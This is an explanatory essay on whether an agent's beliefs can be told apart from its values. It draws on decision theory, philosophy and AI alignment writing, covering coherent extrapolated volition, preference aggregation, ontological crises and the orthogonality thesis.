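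They also tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell at about the expected rate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. The theorem requires that the environment doesn't change and that the agent sees all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

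Richens and colleagues infer an agent's model of the world from its behaviour and its goals. They compare this with two older methods: planning, which derives behaviour from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a model. Because the observer must already know the agent's goals, their method does not discover its beliefs and values together. It also recovers the true probabilities in the agent's environment, not the agent's opinions about them. To recover those opinions, we have to assume that the agent's acts would nearly always do well if its model were correct.

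Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much of an agent's behaviour an observer can predict when the agent's circumstances change. They assume that the agent maximises a utility the observer can see, and that it has correct beliefs about what each act leads to in its original environment. They call the second assumption *grounding*. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if the patient does badly. About 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment B, but only half do on treatment A. The hospital then starts giving everyone a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy.

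We can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer, even though B seems the obvious choice, because it has never seen what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%. It might expect anywhere from none to all of them to do well on treatment B, for an average between 0.4 and 1. The average for treatment A could be between 0.2 and 0.8, so B's average could be anywhere from 0.4 lower than A's to 0.8 higher. If 90% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, the ranges would have been 0.9 to 1 for B and 0.45 to 0.55 for A, and we could have been sure that the AI would choose B.

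The observer can predict much less if the AI's utility differs from the one he sees. If the AI cares about something that is present in at least 90% of the cases where a patient does well, the lowest possible value for the advantage of B over A falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's utility is related to the one he sees, it falls to −1, the bottom of the scale, and he can't predict anything about the AI's choice from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that even an observer who knows the AI's utility can never tell from its behaviour whether it thinks a patient would have done equally well if he had belonged to a different group, which is how they define a fair decision.

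### Looking inside the agent

A weight that hangs from a spring returns to its resting position after someone pulls it down. The stretch in the spring carries information about where the weight is, so we could call it a belief. The stretch also determines the force that pulls the weight back, so we could call it a desire. Since both labels apply to the same quantity, nothing in the spring could be a belief without also being a desire.

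In the simplest kind of thermostat, a metal strip bends when it is cold and switches on the heating when it has bent far enough. The strip both registers the temperature and determines when the heating comes on. Adding a dial that changes how far the strip has to bend starts to separate these two jobs, because turning the dial changes what the thermostat does at a given temperature but not how far the strip bends. From outside, an accurate thermostat set to 21 degrees still looks exactly like one that is set to 20 and reads a degree too low. If we open them up, we can compare each strip with a good thermometer to find out which thermostat has the fault.

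Neuroscientists have looked for a similar division in the brain. In 2005, Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people who were waiting to win or lose money, and varied the amount and the probability. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain, rose with the size of a possible gain. Activity in the mesial prefrontal cortex, near the front, also rose with the probability of the gain, and was related to people's estimates of that probability. This is some evidence that the brain represents probability separately from value, though the prefrontal region seems to combine the two.

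Such a scan doesn't show that activity in either region is a belief or a desire. A signal that rises with the probability of winning might represent a credence, or it might represent excitement, which also rises with that probability. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to do what we did with the thermostat. If the signal represents a credence, it should change when the person gets new evidence and stay the same when only the prize changes, and altering it should affect all her choices that depend on that credence. Beliefs and desires don't need separate regions, since the same neurons could carry both in different patterns of activity.

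Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a formal test for whether a physical system's inner states can count as beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world.) A system passes if its inner states change as beliefs about the hidden part should, and if it acts optimally given those beliefs and some goal. An interpretation must therefore fit the system's inner states as well as its outward behaviour. But a system may pass under more than one interpretation, so passing doesn't show which beliefs and goals it has.

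### Whether there is a fact to discover

A *realist* about beliefs and values thinks that people really have them, whether or not anyone can find out what they are. An *interpretivist* thinks that to have a belief or a desire is just to be usefully describable as having it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing a system the *intentional stance*. From this stance, we can say that a bear hibernates because it believes food will be scarce in winter, even if we don't know what happens in its brain.

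*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) makes part of this idea precise. An interpretation of a system consists of an environment the system might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once. Beliefs and goals are hard to separate in this scheme because a single mathematical object represents both.

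Suppose a man needs to get an urgent message to his sister. He has sent her a text, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it arrived. If it did, she would see another text too. If it didn't, her mobile is broken and he can reach her only on her landline, so he rings the landline. We could say that he now believes the text failed, or that he believes it probably arrived but knows his next action matters only if it didn't. McGregor and colleagues prove that any system that is optimal in their sense can be described in both ways. In the first description, the system updates its beliefs on what it observes and also on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. In the second, it updates only on what it observes, but places no value on succeeding again.

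Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. If we say that a stone believes it will succeed whatever it does, then whatever it does is optimal. If a system's behaviour involves no chance, we can also make that behaviour the only optimal one by saying that the system believes it will fail if it does anything else. So the fact that a system's behaviour is consistent with some set of beliefs and goals is not evidence that it is an agent. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine which interpretations are better, and suspect that the answer involves the limits of a system's memory and reasoning. Interpretivists need such an answer because Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others.

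The philosopher Lyle Zynda used another reinterpretation in 2000 to question realism. Suppose we replace each of the original walker's credences p with b = 9p + 1. Her numbers for rain and no rain become 6.4 and 4.6, which aren't probabilities because they add up to 11. But if we multiply each utility by b − 1 instead of p, taking the umbrella scores 45 and leaving it scores 36, so she still takes it. If our only reason for saying she has probabilities is that they fit her preferences, we have just as much reason to say she has Zynda's numbers.

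A realist can answer that the two descriptions express the same facts on different scales. Both imply that she thinks rain is more likely than not, and we can convert either number into the other without knowing anything about what she wants. The superstitious walker is a more serious challenge because she disagrees with the original walker about whether rain depends on the umbrella, and changing the scale can't remove that disagreement.

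Many philosophers, as Easwaran notes, think beliefs should be judged first by whether they are true, and that standard doesn't involve choice. By this measure, the superstitious walker's credence is poor because rain doesn't depend on umbrellas, and the original walker's is good, even though both do equally well by their own utilities. This gives us a reason to care which walker we are dealing with, but it doesn't prove that there is always a fact about which one it is.

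Agreement between methods that rely on different assumptions would be better evidence for realism. The observer could infer the wife's credence from her bets on the drug trial, ask what she would prefer if the chances were even, and find out what the doctors have told her. If all three pointed to about 1/3, the best explanation would be that she has a credence of about 1/3, and that it affects everything she says and does about her husband's recovery. An interpretivist could accept this too, since the agreement would make one interpretation much more useful than the others. But if the methods gave different answers, a realist would look for the method that had gone wrong, while an interpretivist might conclude that she had no definite credence.

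A new goal can sometimes show whether a belief or a value explains what an agent does. Suppose a man says that flying is safer than driving, but drives 600 miles to avoid a flight. We might doubt that he believes what he says. If he then books a flight for his daughter because he wants her to be safe, he probably does believe it, and drives himself because he hates flying. But if he tells her to drive too, and still insists that flying is safer, it is much harder to tell what he believes.

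## What depends on telling beliefs from values

Someone who wants to help the man who won't fly needs to know why he drives instead. If he thinks planes are dangerous, she can show him the accident figures. If he hates flying, the figures won't help, and she might look up trains instead. Most people think they can correct a friend's beliefs but should respect what he wants, so they treat the two differently even when both lead to the same behaviour.

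### Correcting beliefs and respecting values

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied this idea to a powerful artificial agent that would act for all of humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that giving him box A would not really help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. The agent would act on the wishes that people still shared after this extrapolation.

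Wei Dai pointed out in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* that extrapolated volition relies on separating beliefs from values, because it replaces people's wrong beliefs but treats their values with much more respect. Nesov replied that the choice between representations is not very interesting, since it is only a matter of interpretation and doesn't change behaviour. Wei Dai answered that if the choice doesn't matter, that seems to be an argument against the proposal.

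The original walker and the superstitious one have the same preferences, and both take an umbrella. Suppose a helper knows that the chance of rain is 0.6 whatever anyone carries, and gives them both this belief without changing their utilities.

| | Original walker | Superstitious walker |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leaving it, before the correction | 4 | 3.5 |
| Leaving it, after the correction | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 35 = 14 |

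The original walker should still take her umbrella, but the superstitious one should now leave hers at home. Nesov is right that the choice of representation makes no difference as long as nobody interferes. But it can affect what the agent should do once someone changes the beliefs and holds the utilities fixed.

Ordinary evidence doesn't have this effect. If both walkers learn the same fact, their preferences still match, because updating P and Q by the same rule preserves the agreement. So a helper who only gives people information, or who starts from a person's own prior and adds what he has observed, never has to decide which description is correct. Fred's case is easy because looking in the boxes would change his mind. But a year of practice walks would not cure the superstitious walker. The helper would have to overwrite her beliefs, which he could do safely only if he knew what they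 were.

In a mailing-list discussion of his proposal, Yudkowsky noted that the original mathematics of expected utility is a method for deducing what people want from what they decide. An agent limited to that method couldn't tell the walkers apart, but the agent he had in mind might also have a complete readout of each person's brain.

Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate a person's volition would change some of their values as well as their beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. This uses Fred's other desires to correct his desire to kill Steve. Extrapolation therefore needs a way to tell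 Fred's wishes from his beliefs, and also to tell which of those wishes he would stand by.

### Combining people who disagree

A group that has to choose for all its members faces the problem on a larger scale. John Harsanyi proved the classic result in 1955 for members whose utilities differ but who agree on every probability. He assumed that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

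The group's utility for an option can depend only on the members' expected utilities, since two options that match on these leave everyone indifferent. An even lottery between two options gives each member an expected utility halfway between those of the two options, and it must do the same for the group. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, does this for every lottery. If two people have equal weights, an outcome worth 10 to one and 0 to the other is then as good as one worth 5 to each. Broome remarks that such preferences seem, at least at first sight, to deny the value of equality. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), Harsanyi claimed that his sum was the utilitarianism of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick.

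The result no longer holds when people also have different beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, report that Philippe Mongin and others had proved that, in Savage's theory, a group cannot combine its members' beliefs and tastes if it must follow every unanimous preference and no single member may dictate. They think the unanimity requirement is at fault, and give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel.

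| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first man | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Utility for the second man | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Each man wants to fight if he is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that he will win. Gilboa and colleagues suppose that both are at least 85% sure. At 85%, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for each, so both prefer it to staying at home. But their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins. Averaging their beliefs and utilities could favour the duel only if one man's beliefs had almost all the weight and his utility had more than 40 times the weight of the other's.

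Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a group need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. They require the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. They prove that this weaker condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, defend a related condition on the grounds that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Besides a unanimous preference, they require that some single belief would justify everyone's choice if they all held it. The duel fails this test, because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6 to justify his choice and below 1/6 to justify his opponent's.

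These remedies work only if we can tell the men's beliefs from their values. We can lower each man's credence that he will win from 0.85 to 0.5 and rescale his utilities to compensate, as in the umbrella table. Winning is then worth 1.7 to him and losing −1.5, so fighting still has an expected utility of 0.1. The men now agree that the odds are even, and their utilities add up to 0.2 whoever wins. The duel therefore passes both tests and is better than no duel, although each man would still make the same choices as before. Anyone who thinks that nothing depends on the distinction has to explain which verdict on the duel the group should accept.

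Agreement on probabilities isn't always a good sign either. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the objection that people may agree only because they haven't pooled what they know. For example, two sisters, Clara and Dora, are looking for a ring worth £100 to them. It is in one of the three drawers of a locked cabinet, and breaking open the middle drawer would cost £60. Clara knows that the ring isn't in the left drawer, and Dora knows that it isn't in the right one. Each gives the middle drawer a probability of 1/2, expects only £50 from opening it, and would rather leave it shut. The 2004 condition requires the group to leave it shut too, even though the sisters would know that the ring was in the middle drawer if they talked.

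The group could instead adopt its members' preferences about final outcomes and use its own beliefs about how likely those outcomes are. Broome calls this the *ex post* approach and once argued for it. Democracy may require a government to act on what people want without requiring it to act on what they believe. But the approach needs outcomes whose value doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and Jeffrey's theory has none. Broome considers this objection strong but not conclusive, because complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes.

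### Weights that follow the predictions

Andrew Critch considered an agent that acts over time for several people whose beliefs may differ. He asked how it could choose a policy that can't be made better for one person without being made worse for another, judging by each person's own beliefs. He showed that the agent must give more weight to the utilities of people whose predictions succeed and less to those of people whose predictions fail, rather than simply averaging their beliefs and averaging their utilities.

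Suppose two sisters, Clara and Dora, hire an assistant to manage a field that is worth 1 to whichever of them gets to use it. The assistant starts by giving their interests equal weight. Clara gives a wet spring a probability of 0.9, and Dora gives it 0.3. After the spring, the assistant multiplies each sister's weight by the probability she had given to the weather that occurred. The ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.3 after a wet spring, or three to one in Clara's favour, and 0.1 to 0.7 after a dry one, or seven to one in Dora's favour. Clara therefore gets the field if the spring is wet, and Dora gets it if the spring is dry. In advance, Clara values this arrangement at 0.9 and Dora at 0.7, whereas sharing the field equally would be worth 0.5 to each.

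Both sisters would sign this contract, but as a bet, because their beliefs conflict. Gilboa and colleagues say a group need not endorse this kind of agreement. Critch's rule suits people who have to be persuaded to cooperate, since each will judge the deal by her own beliefs. It is less suited to a government that wants to know what would actually be good for its citizens, because a person can lose influence over all later decisions by making one bad forecast.

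### Adding the arrows

Demski suggested a simpler way to combine people's beliefs and values, though he had not worked it out in detail. In the picture of arrows, a person's arrow for a proposition has a width P, which is the proposition's probability, and a height Q, which is P times its desirability. He proposed adding different people's arrows for the same proposition. The slope of the total would be the group's desirability for that proposition.

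This can overturn a unanimous preference, as the following case shows.

| | Clara | Dora | Sum of their arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Desirability of A | 10 | 1 | (1 + 0.4)/0.5 = 2.8 |
| Probability of B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Desirability of B | 9 | 0 | (3.6 + 0)/0.5 = 7.2 |

Both sisters prefer A, yet B gets a much higher total. Whoever thinks a proposition more likely has more influence on its slope, so the total for B mostly reflects Clara's 9 and the total for A mostly reflects Dora's 1. The result also depends on where we set the zero point, which is arbitrary. If we subtract 9 from all of Clara's desirabilities, her preferences stay the same, but A now gets 1 and B gets 0. Fixing the zero point by a rule doesn't solve the problem. Broome sets it at each person's overall prospects, and the numbers in the table already fit that rule if everything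 other than A and B averages −9.2 for Clara and −0.8 for Dora.

Broome's theorems partly support Demski's suggestion. They apply to a group that follows every unanimous preference and has preferences that fit Jeffrey's theory, provided that each member cares about something to which all the others are indifferent. With the zero points set in his way, the group's Q must be a weighted sum of its members' Qs, as Demski suggests. But his suggestion has a difficulty with probabilities, because Broome also proves that the members must all agree about the probability of anything that is neither good nor bad news for any of them.

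Suppose the group considers two such neutral propositions, M and N, equally likely, but Clara thinks N is likelier. Let A be a proposition that is good for Clara, neutral for Dora, and incompatible with M and with N. Clara prefers "A or M" to "A or N" because N, being likelier in her view, would dilute the good news more. Dora is indifferent, so the group ought to side with Clara. But since the group considers M and N equally likely, it must be indifferent too. If Clara and Dora disagree about the probabilities of a coin toss that matters to neither of them, no way of merging their preferences can respect every unanimous preference. A Jeffrey-Bolker rotation can't remove the disagreement, because it never changes the probability of neutral propositions.

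Adding arrows works in special cases. In one of Broome's examples, two people have different probabilities, and the group's P and Q are the averages of theirs. The group never goes against a preference they share, even though no utility function for the group is the sum of theirs. But these two people agree about everything that is neutral to both. Broome had expected that the freedom to exchange probability for utility would make Harsanyi's theorem easier to prove in Jeffrey's theory, but found that it made the proof harder. Critch's rule avoids the reversal in the table because it adds the expected utilities of whole policies and never divides by a merged probability.

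### When the picture of the world changes

Learning where the diamond is doesn't change what Fred wants, because his picture of the world already includes diamonds and boxes. Other discoveries replace that picture. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer know what its goal means. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* because the agent's ontology, its account of what exists, has changed.

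De Blanc tested a way to resolve such crises on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's method translates between the new squares and the old ones in both directions, so that the agent can use either model to simulate the other. For instance, the agent should be able to translate its position into the old model, predict the result of a move there, translate that result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The method searches for the translations that give the smallest errors, measured by KL divergence.

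In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one. The new second square matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the new middle square was about half old second and half old third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

But suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The same translation makes the fourth square of the new corridor worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Nothing the agent could observe would show that the middle square should be worth about 0.5. Jessica Taylor makes a similar criticism of such methods in the discussion of *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). One could choose the translation that least distorts the old picture, but she thinks the choice of how to measure distortion looks more like a preference than something rationality can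 settle.

The third square also illustrates what John Wentworth calls the *pointers problem*. The two middle squares of the old corridor look the same, so the agent wants something that it can't see. An assistant that asked the agent to rate what it sees would never learn that it prefers one of these squares to the other. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. If a genocide is taking place in one world but doesn't appear in the pictures, he will rank that world as highly as one without it, though he would much prefer the second. He values a hidden feature of the world as he understands it. The AI has to find what corresponds to this feature in its own model, and there may be nothing. For example, if the corridor really has five squares, an accurate model contains nothing that corresponds to the third square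 of four.

An agent could avoid both problems by valuing only its own observations, since the range of possible observations stays the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this for artificial agents because their designers care about the world, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for it.

Ontological crises count against the idea that an agent can always improve its beliefs without changing its values, but they do not show that beliefs and values are the same. Two agents could accept the evidence that the corridor has five squares and still disagree about which square is now the right one to stand on.

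### Whether values change as intelligence grows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky argues for it by asking us to imagine that aliens will pay us to make paperclips. We could work out how to make many of them, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations. He also holds a stronger version, that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal.

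In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects both the stronger version and the opposite view, that all agents come to share the same goals as they become more intelligent. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change agents' values without making them all the same, and that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

One of Taylor's arguments uses the exchange of probability and utility. Part of any value could be redescribed as belief, and beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, so she thinks values are unlikely to stay fixed. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. The exchange lets us describe the change as a change in values, but we could equally describe it as a change in beliefs alone, so the argument gives no reason to abandon the view that values stay fixed.

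Her argument from logical induction is harder to answer. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, by running a market in which simpler programs bet on the results. Some statements are undecidable, meaning they can be neither proved nor refuted. Different inductors can settle on different credences for these statements, and in this respect the credences resemble values. But the credences also shift before settling to fit the inductor's other credences, as beliefs do, and an inductor generally can't determine in advance which statements are undecidable. The argument shows that a reasoner can have attitudes that fall between beliefs and values, but not that every reasoner's goals must be attitudes of this kind.

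Taylor also points out that people who think more about ethics often change what they care about. Someone may notice that she gives less weight to a stranger's pain than to a neighbour's, find no good reason for the difference, and start to weigh the two equally. This is hard to describe as learning a new fact while her utility function stays the same. People can also switch between calling altruism an end and calling it a means to their own happiness while behaving much the same.

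Defenders of orthogonality can accept much of this, because the weaker thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely. One reader replied to Taylor that an agent of any intelligence could still have any coherent utility function, as long as the function refers to things that resemble what really exists. Another objected that people often have goals they can't work out how to achieve. Taylor answered that the limit is on having the goal at all, since an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty the way mathematicians do. This is a good reason to think that simple minds can't have every goal, but it doesn't rule out a brilliant mind with a simple goal, which is the case that most worries people about artificial agents.

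Taylor replies that the story about the aliens replaces a strange value with strange beliefs, and that beliefs change with thought. A more intelligent paperclip maker might revise its opinion of which aliens were honest. But doubts about the aliens would matter only to an agent that made paperclips for pay, not to one that wanted them for their own sake. The second agent might still have to decide what counted as a paperclip after its picture of the world had changed.

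A comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* gives a practical example from the game *Minecraft*. An agent rewarded only for beating the game fails to learn, while one rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to win, even though it was not trained to value winning. This suggests that some goals are easier to combine with competence than others, at least for a given training method. But Ng, Harada and Russell showed that programmers can add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. The difficulty in *Minecraft* may therefore be in teaching an agent to pursue the goal, not in combining that goal with intelligence.

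Nobody has a good way to measure how closely values depend on intelligence. On a scale where 90 degrees means values are independent of intelligence and 0 means intelligence determines them, Taylor's intuitive guess is 3 degrees, though she isn't sure exactly what question she is answering. A reader guessed 60. Wei Dai told her that someone might still find a general method for translating values into a new picture of the world, and that her failure to find a satisfactory one was very weak evidence that none exists. She replied that new theories in physics have rarely preserved the structure of the old ones, so some distortion in translation seems unavoidable.

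If Taylor is right, people can't hand their present values unchanged to a much more intelligent successor, and extrapolating Fred's wishes will alter them. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this. He imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could say how to design an artificial agent, and asked whether the present Fred would recognise the person he had become. He proposed giving distant versions of a person more power to forbid than to command. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't now understand, the agent shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.
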